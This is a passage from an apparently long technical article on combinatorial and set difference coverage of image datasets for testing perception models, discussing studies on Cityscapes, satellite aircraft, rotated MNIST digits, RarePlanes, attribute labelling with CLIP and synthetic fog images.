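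Coverage can fall sharply as *t* increases. Every attribute value appears in the table, so coverage is 100% at *t* = 1, but the images occupy only five of the ten allowed cells, so it is 50% at *t* = 3. Real test sets show a similar decline. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites an analysis of tests that engineers wrote by hand for Bombardier Transportation. On average, these covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations. A set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software also lacked some pairs.

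Total coverage can be high even when one pair of attributes is poorly covered, so Kuhn and colleagues also calculate coverage for each pair. In the six images, it is 80% for light and glare, 75% for glare and hidden, and 67% for light and hidden. They then report the share of pairs that reach a chosen level. Here, two of the three pairs reach 75%.

### Which combinations count as possible

Without a written rule about glare at night, coverage of the six images drops to 11/16 (69%) and can never exceed 15/16 (94%), however many images the team collects. Someone who sees 94% would have to inspect the missing pair to learn that it is impossible.

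Cheng and colleagues built a model with six attributes and 70 pairs of attribute values for a detector of cars ahead. One pair is impossible because it puts the vehicle in the second lane of a one-lane road. Their constraint excludes this pair, and 11 images cover the other 69. Without the constraint, coverage could not exceed 98.6%.

A wrong constraint causes the opposite problem. If a constraint ruled out glare in the evening, coverage of the six images would rise to 11/14, or 79%, with no new images. It would also hide a real gap, as ruling out rain with a dry street would in the Bosch model.

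Some analysts avoid writing constraints by counting only combinations that occur somewhere in their data. Kuhn and colleagues consider this reasonable for very large datasets from domains with many physical constraints. However, a short simulation might include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Counting only observed combinations would then give the simulation 100% coverage, even though a vehicle could easily encounter snow in sunshine.

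If coverage is between 0% and 100%, excluding an impossible combination always raises it, because no correctly labelled image can contain that combination. Excluding combinations that are possible but irrelevant can lower coverage, as it did in Stefani, Christensen and colleagues' (2026) study of aircraft collision avoidance, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divided relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of data occupied only 6,455 cells, or 3.36%. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, or were too far apart to come dangerously close in the time left. The data occupied 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the data had occupied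 a larger share of the removed cells (3.9%) than of the remaining ones.

### Asking for more than one image

One image is enough to cover a combination in the formula above. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues proposed a weighted version, quantitative *k*-projection coverage, in which important combinations need more. "Projection" means looking at only *k* attributes at a time, so *k* plays the same role as *t*. Experts give each value a whole-number weight. The number of images that a combination *c* requires, *W*(*c*), is the product of the weights of its values. If *N*(*c*) is the number of images that contain *c*, then

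coverage = Σ min(*N*(*c*), *W*(*c*)) / Σ *W*(*c*),

where both sums run over all allowed combinations of *k* values. With every weight set to 1, this is ordinary combinatorial coverage.

Suppose "night" and "partly hidden" each have a weight of 2 and all other values have a weight of 1. A partly hidden pedestrian at night then requires four images, and the 15 allowed pairs require 24 in total. The six images still score 11, so their coverage falls from 73% to 46%. Three of them show daylight without glare, but that pair counts only once, so extra easy images can't make up for missing night images.

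Cheng and colleagues also allow adding the weights or taking the largest instead of multiplying them. With addition, a hidden pedestrian at night would still require four images, but an ordinary pair would require two. The weights are expert judgements about importance and have no statistical basis.

Looking at *k* attributes at a time helps most when there are many attributes. With *n* attributes of *v* values each and no constraints, covering every cell takes at least *v*ⁿ images, which grows exponentially with *n*. There are only C(*n*, *k*) × *v*ᵏ *k*-way combinations, which is polynomial in *n* for a fixed *k*, and one image per combination is always enough. If the weights go up to β, at most βᵏ times as many images are needed, which is still polynomial in *n*.

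Cheng and colleagues give an example with 20 attributes, each of which must have three values because they count 3,486,784,401 cells (3²⁰). They give the number of three-way combinations as 10,260, which is 1,140 × 9. The correct number is 30,780, because there are C(20, 3) = 1,140 ways to choose three attributes and each choice has 27 combinations of values. As the table shows, a 21st attribute greatly increases the number of cells but adds little to the other counts.

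| Attributes considered at a time | Combinations, 20 attributes | Combinations, 21 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 63 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 1,890 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 35,910 |
| all | 3,486,784,401 | 10,460,353,203 |

### How hard coverage is to compute

Counting the combinations in a dataset is easy, but constraints make the denominator of the coverage ratio hard to compute. For coverage of whole cells, the denominator is the number of cells that satisfy the constraints. Cheng and colleagues show that computing this number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

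For a fixed *k*, the program can instead check whether each *k*-way combination can be part of any allowed cell. Each check requires finding only one solution to a formula, which is generally easier than counting them all. Cheng and colleagues place this version of the problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Without constraints, the program can skip these checks, and the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

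Choosing which images to add is easy at *k* = 1 without constraints, since each new image can supply one missing value of every attribute until none is missing. At *k* = 3, Cheng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a single new image could raise coverage by a given amount. Their tool therefore uses integer programming to find the most useful next image. For the car detector, they started with five images, and the tool chose the other six, which they produced with the CARLA simulator.

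Memory can also run short at higher strengths. A model with 38 yes/no attributes has C(38, 6) × 2⁶, or about 177 million, six-way combinations. *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (2026) estimates coverage as tests arrive one at a time, using as little memory as possible.

### Measuring distance instead of counting cells

Cells require bins for continuous attributes such as rainfall, and the result depends on where the bin edges are. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, give the example of an age limit that makes a 35-year-old "young" and a 36-year-old "old". They instead call a point covered if at least a chosen number of data points lie within a chosen distance of it. That distance is the radius of a sphere around each data point, or a hypersphere if there are more than three attributes.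 The result then depends on the radius. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, summarise a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, which found that one hypersphere measure can exceed 100%. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, needs no radius. But a new image inside the hull doesn't change its size, even if the image fills a large gap. The hull is also a poor guide for raw pixels, since test images usually lie outside the hull of the training images, according to *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023). Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which adds up a smooth bump around each data point and shows where data are sparse. All these methods need a meaningful distance, so they suit rainfall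 and speed better than unordered values such as the road user's pose. Stefani and colleagues add that neither geometric nor combinatorial coverage shows whether the data follow the frequencies expected in operation.

### The Cityscapes and Audi datasets

Gladisch and colleagues measured the pairwise coverage of two public datasets of street scenes, Cityscapes and one from Audi. They lacked detailed records of the conditions in each image, so they used the pixel labels instead. Each label class became a yes/no attribute, which for Cityscapes gave the 34-attribute model described earlier. They used a threshold of 50 pixels to decide whether a class was present.

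| Dataset | Images | Label classes | Pairs of values | Pairwise coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| Audi, training and validation | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

The validation set has lower coverage, so it can't reveal errors on some pairs that the training set contains. Set difference coverage measures this mismatch directly.

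These percentages show which kinds of object appear together. They don't cover time of day, pose or occlusion, and the closest they come to weather is an Audi class called "rain dirt", so a dataset recorded entirely on dry summer afternoons could still score high.

Some Cityscapes classes are also artefacts of the recording or labelling. Every training image contains "ego vehicle", the car that carries the camera, and "out of ROI", the area outside the region of interest. None contains "license plate", presumably because the annotators labelled plates as part of something else. An attribute that never changes misses at least two of its four combinations with every other attribute. These three classes account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them the training set's coverage would be about 98%. The validation set also lacks tunnels, and leaving out all four classes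 would raise its coverage to about 93%.

PICT listed four additional images that would complete the training set. Three of them must not show the ego vehicle, which would require moving the camera or cropping the picture. If the camera's position is fixed, "ego vehicle absent" is an impossible value that nobody has excluded, like glare at night. The missing tunnels are a real gap that a recording team could fill.

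Even 100% coverage would be an undemanding standard, because PICT covers all 2,244 pairs with 13 tests. Each image contains 561 pairs, one for each choice of two classes, so the 2,307 Cityscapes training images contain nearly 1.3 million pairs, counting repeats. If a coin toss decided whether each class was present in a row of values, a given pair would be missing from eight rows with a probability of 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Eight random rows would therefore contain about 90% of the pairs, as many as the training images do. Twelve would roughly match the coverage of the Audi dataset.

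Real streets don't mix objects as evenly as coin tosses do, so the comparison doesn't mean that the recording teams chose badly. But it shows that 13 images could score higher than any of these datasets, even though 13 images are too few to test a pedestrian detector adequately.

The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage. In the Audi dataset, 602 of the 703 pairs of classes had all four combinations, and the other 101 lacked exactly one. The classes with the most missing combinations were rain dirt, speed bumps and the ego car. A team could use the list to plan a drive over speed bumps in the rain.

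## Comparing training and test data, and whether coverage predicts accuracy

The separate coverage figures for the Cityscapes training and validation images don't show how far the two sets of pairs overlap. A detector learns from its training images, so testers would like to know how many of the combinations in their test images it has never met. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of this, set difference coverage, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. For a test set *T* and a training set *S*,

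set difference coverage of *T* against *S* = (number of *t*-way combinations in *T* but not in *S*) / (number of *t*-way combinations in *T*).

The result is 0 if the training set contains every combination in the test set, and 1 if it contains none of them. Despite the name, a high value means the training data cover the test data poorly.

Suppose the six street images from the earlier example, which contain 11 pairs of values, are the training set, and these three are the test set:

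| Test image | Light | Glare from the sun | Pedestrian partly hidden | Pair missing from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | night | no | yes | night with hidden |
| 2 | evening | yes | no | evening with glare |
| 3 | day | no | no | none |

The test images contain nine different pairs, and two of them are missing from the training images, so the set difference coverage is 2/9, or 22%. In the other direction, four of the 11 training pairs are missing from the test images (day with glare, for example), which gives 4/11, or 36%. The detector has had no chance to learn the two pairs missing from training. It may have learned the four missing from the test images, but it isn't tested on them. Adding training images can reduce the first figure, and adding test images can reduce the second.

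Neither calculation needs a list of constraints, because impossible combinations such as glare at night occur in neither set. But possible combinations missing from both sets also go unnoticed. No image in either set shows a partly hidden pedestrian in glare, and neither percentage reflects that gap.

### Aircraft in California

Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with a network that had to decide whether satellite photographs from California contained an aircraft. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, give most of the details of the calculation. They described each photograph by 12 numbers (the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness) and divided each number's range into three bins. Pairing each bin with the two possible answers, "plane" and "no plane", gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.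 The image counts below come from Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*.

| | Southern California | Northern California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |
| Result when trained here and tested on the other region | 93% accuracy, a clear drop | no drop |

The northern images cover 98% of the pairs in the southern images, and the southern images cover 88% of the pairs in the northern ones. Accuracy fell only when a model trained on southern images was tested on northern ones, even though the southern training set was about twice as large. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that set difference coverage could have predicted this surprising result.

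One pair of regions is weak evidence for that conclusion. Only one direction showed a drop, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the right one. Kuhn says in his slides that much more work is needed to understand how such differences relate to accuracy.

The missing pairs also can't explain most of the errors. All eight involve photographs of planes that are either unusually dark or unusually varied in colour or brightness. Cody and colleagues later found 146 northern images with a combination of five attributes, including the answer, that the southern images lacked. Any image with a missing pair also has a missing five-way combination, so the eight pairs occur in at most 146 images. At 93% accuracy, the network misclassified about 760 northern images, so even if it got all 146 wrong, they would make up less than a fifth of its errors. The missing pairs may still reflect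 a broader difference between the regions that the colour statistics barely record.

Cody and colleagues then added the 146 images to the southern training set. Accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96%, compared with 95% after adding 146 northern images at random. Choosing 157 images by all five-way combinations, including those without the answer, gave 97%, compared with 95% for a random choice. But moving the unusual images into the training set also removed them from the test set. If they were all difficult, that alone could have raised accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, enough to explain the first advantage and much of the second. Testing both networks on the same images would have shown whether the advantage came from better training data.

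*Temporal Feature Interaction for Robust Remote Sensing Image Change Detection* compares transfer between two aerial-image datasets used for detecting changes on the ground. Most models of two types lost more accuracy in one direction, while models of a third type lost more in the other. This suggests a further limit of set difference coverage, which depends only on the data and so would give the same prediction for all of these models.

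### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the measure on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles.

Cody and colleagues described each image by four attributes. The first was the digit itself, and the second was whether it contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. The third was the average pixel value, in four bins. The fourth came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoder on upright digits, reduced its numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. The fourth attribute was the region an image fell in.

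They counted pairs of values and called a rotated image uncovered if it contained at least one pair missing from the upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Share of images uncovered | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
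| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 17% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 32% | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, and Cody and colleagues present this as evidence that coverage correlates with error. But the third column counts training pairs that are missing from the test data. The fourth column counts test pairs that are missing from the training data, so one would expect it to matter more, yet it shows no such trend. It is 7% at both 15° and 75°, where accuracy is 95% and 20% respectively.

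The aircraft study found the opposite. Accuracy fell when 12% of the test pairs were missing from training and only 2% of the training pairs were missing from the test set. Anyone applying the digit rule to the aircraft would have predicted a drop from north to south, but there was none.

The third column probably rises because the rotated images become less varied in the autoencoder's coordinates. The two percentages at 90° imply that the rotated digits contain about a fifth fewer distinct pairs than the upright ones. Anything else that changes steadily with rotation, including the angle itself, would also correlate with accuracy here.

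Comparing covered with uncovered images at the same angle gives better evidence, because it holds rotation constant and uses the expected direction. At 45°, accuracy is 49% on covered images and 18% on uncovered ones, and the gap is also large at every other angle. Uncovered pairs therefore help identify difficult images.

The network misclassified about 5,600 of the 10,000 images at 45°. About three quarters of those errors were on covered images, so a lack of coverage identifies only some of the errors. The network is also far less accurate on covered images at 45° than on upright images. A tester who took full coverage as a sign that the network would classify an image correctly would be wrong about half the time.

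Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with 9,000 digits at 15° and one with 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. The network trained on the second set was about 85% accurate on digits at 30°, 45° and 60°, compared with 73% for the network trained on the first. The share of test pairs missing from training fell only from 7.8% to 7.0%, but the number of uncovered images fell from 1,337 to 232. The second set was larger and included one of the three test angles, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from coverage.

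Uncovered images made poor additional training data in this study. Retraining the upright network on them alone didn't improve its accuracy at 60°, 75° or 90°, and mixing them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Cody and colleagues suggest that uncovered images are edge cases that distort what the network has learned about ordinary digits. Drawing extra images from autoencoder regions that contained an uncovered image worked better.

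### Attributes that nobody can name

In initial experiments without the autoencoder attribute, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. Rotation hardly changes the average pixel value and doesn't change the digit or its loops. The four attributes allow 458 pairs, and 400 of them involve an autoencoder region, so that attribute largely determines the result.

This is a serious limitation for testing by semantic attributes. An engineer can ask a recording team for pedestrians at night, but not for images in a particular region of an autoencoder's coordinates. People could have labelled rotation angle, an obvious attribute to add, but every rotated image would then have contained a value missing from the training set, so coverage could not have separated the easier images at 45° from the harder ones.

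*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that the usefulness of coverage has depended heavily on the dataset. It proposes metric learning, which trains a model to place examples of different classes far apart. On six datasets, measuring coverage in the learned coordinates increased the difference in coverage between correctly and incorrectly classified data. This improves prediction, but testers can't tell from a gap in the learned coordinates what to photograph.

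Another difficulty is that the digit and aircraft studies both use the correct answer as an attribute. This can expose gaps in the training data. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), which share their title with the digit paper, describe a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Its training images lacked huskies in snow, a gap that shows up only if "husky" is one of the values. But the correct answer isn't available when a vehicle is in use, so such pairs can't be used to decide whether an image is unfamiliar. The answer is also unknown in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), which applies set difference coverage to choosing which unlabelled data people should label next.

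### The dispute with Li and colleagues

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) criticised structural coverage, which measures activity inside a network, such as the share of its neurons that a test set activates. They argued that natural images occupy very little of the finely divided space that such measures define, while adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the network, occur throughout it. Earlier researchers had reported that tests with high structural coverage found many faults, but Li and colleagues thought this was more likely because those researchers had searched for adversarial examples. Cody and colleagues quote Li and colleagues' report that their first experiments with natural images showed no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of images the network misclassified.

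Cody and colleagues reply that their own results "clearly falsify" those experiments. They accept that the point about adversarial examples may apply to coverage inside a network, but say it doesn't affect set difference coverage, which compares two sets of natural images. They also argue that measuring the data directly is equivalent to measuring the network's input layer, so their results are relevant to the original claim.

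The reply's point about adversarial examples is convincing, but the rest of it isn't. A digit's label and its region in a separate autoencoder are not values in the classifier's input layer. Li and colleagues could be right that structural coverage isn't correlated with error even if some attribute-based measure is. Cody and colleagues also found no correlation when they didn't use the autoencoder attribute.

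Researchers still disagree about structural coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises a 2023 measure by Yuan and colleagues partly because it depends on the order of the tests and is not monotonic, meaning that adding tests can lower it. Ordinary combinatorial coverage has neither problem. Set difference coverage doesn't depend on order, but adding easy test images can improve it. In the street example, a fourth test image of a partly hidden pedestrian by day would reduce it from 2/9 to 2/10, although the detector would be no better prepared for the other three images.

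### Leaving out one value at a time

Comparing two existing datasets can't show which of their many differences caused a drop in accuracy. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer. The experimenters build a test set that contains every value or combination of interest. They remove one of these from the training data, train a network from scratch, and compare its results on test images that contain the removed value or combination with its results on those that don't. They repeat this for each value or combination, keeping the size of the training set and all the training settings the same.

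Lanus and colleagues did this in 2024 with RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They measured precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft the network found). The table gives the *p*-value for each attribute, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving out that attribute's values had no effect.

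| Attribute | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biome, such as desert | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, biome, hour and resolution affected both measures, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected neither. The evidence is strongest for biome and hour, the only attributes that remain significant at the more cautious threshold of 0.005, which divides 0.05 by ten to account for the ten tests.

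The *p*-values don't measure how large the effects were, and a large *p*-value doesn't prove that viewing angle is harmless. The analysis also weighted each result by the number of test items, as if the items were independent. But chance variation in a network's training can affect its results on all the items it processed, so the *p*-values may be too small.

Even so, this is the most useful of these experiments for someone building a domain model, because it used attributes that people can name and directly tested whether a gap in the training data did any harm. If viewing angle really made no difference, including it would add many combinations to the coverage calculation without helping to predict errors. The results could differ for another network or for cameras on a car.

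### How often a combination occurs

Set difference coverage treats a pair that appears once in the training data the same as one that appears 10,000 times. But a network adjusts its weights only a little with each example and may learn almost nothing from a single image.

Learning theory provides some support for taking frequency into account. Cody and colleagues' 2020 slides cite a bound of the form

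ε_T ≤ ε_S + *d* + *C*,

where ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the old and new environments, *d* is a distance between the two distributions of data, and *C* is a constant that depends on things like the complexity of the model. That distance depends on how common different kinds of image are. Set difference coverage ignores this, so it can't simply take the place of *d*.

In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech and NIST measured how unevenly combinations occur in training data, which they call skew, and how this affects performance. Skew sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Methods for ranking the importance of individual features did not predict its effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

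These results are evidence against a simple rule such as "collect 100 images of every pair". However, they come from a pilot study of one dataset and several classical algorithms, which usually learn from tables of features. The aircraft, digit and RarePlanes studies all trained networks on images, and such networks may respond differently to skew.

### CODEX

The group at Virginia Tech has built many of these methods into a tool called CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer). According to Lanus and colleagues, it calculates coverage and set difference coverage, plots a model's performance against them, and identifies images that would fill a gap. It can also build a dataset of a chosen size in which combinations occur as evenly as possible. The RarePlanes method requires this kind of dataset.

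They describe a user who has a model trained in the desert and an upcoming mission in the Arctic. If the training data cover the new conditions well enough, the user can deploy the model. Otherwise, the user might choose another model, collect or synthesise the missing images, or have a person supervise the system in conditions its training didn't cover. This comparison works best with attributes such as biome and hour of day, which a planner knows before the mission produces any images. But no one has established how much coverage is enough, and a threshold from the aircraft study would mean little for data with different attributes or bins.

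AIRC (2025), a US research centre for defence acquisition, reports a demonstration of CODEX on machine learning for radio signals. Virginia Tech's *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation* lists a 2025 conference paper about the tool, and papers that apply coverage to bias in face-recognition datasets and combinatorial testing to language models. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* (2024) includes CODEX among its free downloads, along with a separate tool that compares how often combinations occur in two datasets.

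## Labelling images with attributes and making images for empty cells

All the coverage measures require knowing which cell each image belongs to. Public driving datasets seldom include this information, so Gladisch and colleagues had to use pixel labels instead for Cityscapes. A team therefore has to label the images it has, and then find or make images for the cells that are still empty.

### Where labels come from

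The easiest labels to get are those recorded with the images. A car can log the time and its position, and some datasets include more. BDD100k, a large set of driving images, records whether each pedestrian is partly hidden. But logs don't record whether a pedestrian is a child or wears dark clothes.

People can judge such attributes, but labelling ten of them for each of 100,000 pedestrians takes a million judgements. People also make mistakes when a pedestrian is distant or mostly hidden.

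The third option is a vision-language model, which can answer text questions about what an image shows. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 232 concepts from an ODD taxonomy, with ten images per concept. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the intended concept in 73% of images, and the weakest, Molmo-72B, in 45%. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. GPT-4o named the intended concept in 22% to 73% of images, depending on which of nine prompts was used.

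The best prompt split the concepts among five "experts" and had each reason from written definitions. The worst asked for the type of road first and then only for concepts that fit it, so an early mistake could rule out the right answer. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for use on board a vehicle but good enough for offline labelling that people check. Newer models may do better than these four, which date from 2024 or 2025, but most of the images showed clear daytime scenes.

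A prompt can also define an attribute differently from the domain model. The labelling prompt in *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, defines a scene as rainy if the road is wet and reflective, even if no rain is falling. In the Bosch model, a wet street always shows a reflection, so a labeller using this prompt would mark every wet street as rainy. The pair "wet street, no rain" would then appear to have no images, even if the team had many.

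### Label errors in a rare cell

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images belong to a cell, and that the labeller correctly accepts 95% of those that belong (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of those that don't (its specificity).

| | Belong to the cell | Don't belong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to the cell | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not assigned | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

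Only 95 of the 590 images assigned to the cell, or 16%, belong there. If a detector fails on 40% of the images that belong in the cell and 2% of all others, it fails on 38 of the 95 and about 10 of the other 495. The measured failure rate is 48/590, or 8%, so the detector would pass a limit of 10% even though its failure rate on images that belong in the cell is 40%.

False labels can also make an empty cell count as covered. If no image in the dataset belonged to the cell, the labeller would still assign 500 to it, and one is enough for coverage. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to be about 99.9% for 90% of the assigned images to belong to the cell.

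People can correct most of this by checking only the 590 assigned images. That takes about a seventeenth of the work of checking all 10,000 and finds 95 of the 100 that belong. The five it misses may be the most important, because the labeller and the detector will probably have difficulty with the same images, such as one of a child behind a van.

### Searching for weak combinations

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) at the Lamarr Institute, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn search for combinations of attributes on which a model does badly. They start from attributes chosen by experts and label each image using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A search method called SliceLine then examines every value and every pair of values, and ranks them by error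 rate and the number of images they cover.

They also correct the error rates for wrong labels. Let *p* be the share of images labelled with a value that really have it, and *q* the share labelled without it that really lack it. If the model's error rates in these two groups are *e*₁ and *e*₀, then

corrected error rate = [*q* *e*₁ − (1 − *p*) *e*₀] / (*p* + *q* − 1).

In the rare cell above, *p* is 0.161, *q* is 0.9995, *e*₁ is 8.12% and *e*₀ is 2.02%, and the formula recovers the true rate of 40%. In practice *p* is unknown, and Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated it by checking 60 images per value. For the rare cell, about 10 of the 60 should be correctly labelled. If the sample happened to contain 7, the corrected rate would be 55%, and if it contained 13, the rate would be 30%. The formula also assumes that the model under test fails equally often on rightly and wrongly labelled images,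 but their experiments showed that this is not always true.

They first tried the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 portraits that already has labels to compare with. The model under test, an image classifier called ViT-B-16, had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and did so 94.4% of the time. Its main weakness was hats. These are four of the seven combinations that the method ranked highest:

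| Combination | Error rate with CLIP labels | Corrected | With CelebA's own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Across all seven combinations, the correction reduced the average difference from the last column to 10 percentage points, down from 16. It overshot in six cases, which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider safer than underestimating. The ranking was more accurate than the individual figures, since the seven included the six worst combinations according to CelebA's labels. The problem of rare cells also appears here. CLIP assigned 7,393 images to "hat, female", but only 2,947 belong there by CelebA's labels, so at least 60% of the assignments were wrong.

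Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, that street scenes are harder to label than portraits. For three datasets of roads and railways, the 2025 study cropped the images to each pedestrian and estimated the precision and recall of CLIP's labels. Each entry gives precision, then recall.

| Value | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
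| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 95%, 76% | 99%, 70% | 97%, 55% |
| Young | 69%, 93% | 56%, 97% | 42%, 94% |
| Female | 84%, 90% | 97%, 95% | 85%, 87% |
| Bright clothing | 81%, 30% | 85%, 23% | 79%, 66% |

More than half of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled "young" in RailSem19 were not young. An engineer who used such labels to count images of children for the Bosch intersection would count far too many.

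The search still found large differences. A Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100k had a corrected error rate of 22% on a combination that made up 14% of pedestrians, compared with about 6% overall. SETR, a segmentation model, had a corrected error rate of 10% on a combination that made up 9% of pedestrians in Cityscapes, compared with 1.5% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak combinations for both models. For PanopticFCN, a model that combines segmentation with finding individual objects, the worst combination on RailSem19 had a corrected error rate of 100%. That figure is doubtful because the correction overshot so often on the portraits.

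This search is better at finding fairly common weaknesses than rare ones. Before searching, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who took up few pixels, so the boy sixty metres away would probably have been left out. They also used SliceLine's default settings, which exclude any combination with less than 1% of the samples. A combination with exactly 1% scores above zero only if its error rate is more than six times the average.

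### Filling an empty cell

The most direct way to fill an empty cell is to record the scene it describes. A team can drive to a roundabout or hire an actor to crouch behind a parked van, but it has to wait for fog. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) point out that real fog also comes with changes in light and traffic, and that its density can't be chosen. ACDC, a dataset of images taken in real bad weather, has only about 1,000 foggy images, with no calibrated measure of fog density.

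FogDrive, which appeared in July 2026, uses the CARLA simulator instead. It has 666 scenes and 132,996 frames, each in clear air and in fog with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The fog follows a standard formula for each pixel,

*I* = *J* *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−*βd*),

where *J* is the clear image, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and *β* grows with the fog's density. In the densest fog *β* is about 0.06 per metre. A child eight metres from the camera would keep 62% of the original contrast, and one at sixty metres only 3%. Fog and distance therefore interact strongly, and a domain model with fog but not distance would miss this.

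Panwar and colleagues trained a detector on clear images and tested it on the same scenes in each condition. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms, was 0.692 in clear air, then 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 as the fog thickened. Since nothing else in the scenes changed, the fog must have caused the drop. Real recordings rarely allow such a controlled comparison. But FogDrive labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so it can't fill a cell for pedestrians. Panwar and colleagues also advise checking any result on real fog before relying on it.

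A generative image model can make images from a text description, without a 3D scene. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used a combinatorial test set to choose cells, turned each cell into a sentence, and generated images from it with Stable Diffusion. One cell was a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. VGG16, an older classifier, classified 25% of 400 such images as snowploughs. ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, classified 99% of them as minivans, which suggests that the images did show minivans and VGG16 had misclassified them.

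To limit the effect of bad pictures, Metzen and colleagues rank cells by the classifier's median score for the right class. This reduces the influence of a few outliers, but it also hides many real failures. If a classifier fails on 40% of the images in a cell, it still gets the median image right.

*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a repeated cycle for a stated ODD. Engineers would test a model on synthetic images of chosen combinations, using higher strengths only for safety-critical ones. They would then add synthetic training images of the combinations the model handles badly, retrain it and test again. The proposal usefully separates cells where the model has clearly failed from cells with too little data to tell. It includes no experiments, so it is not yet evidence that the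 cycle works.

### Images that don't show what the tester asked for
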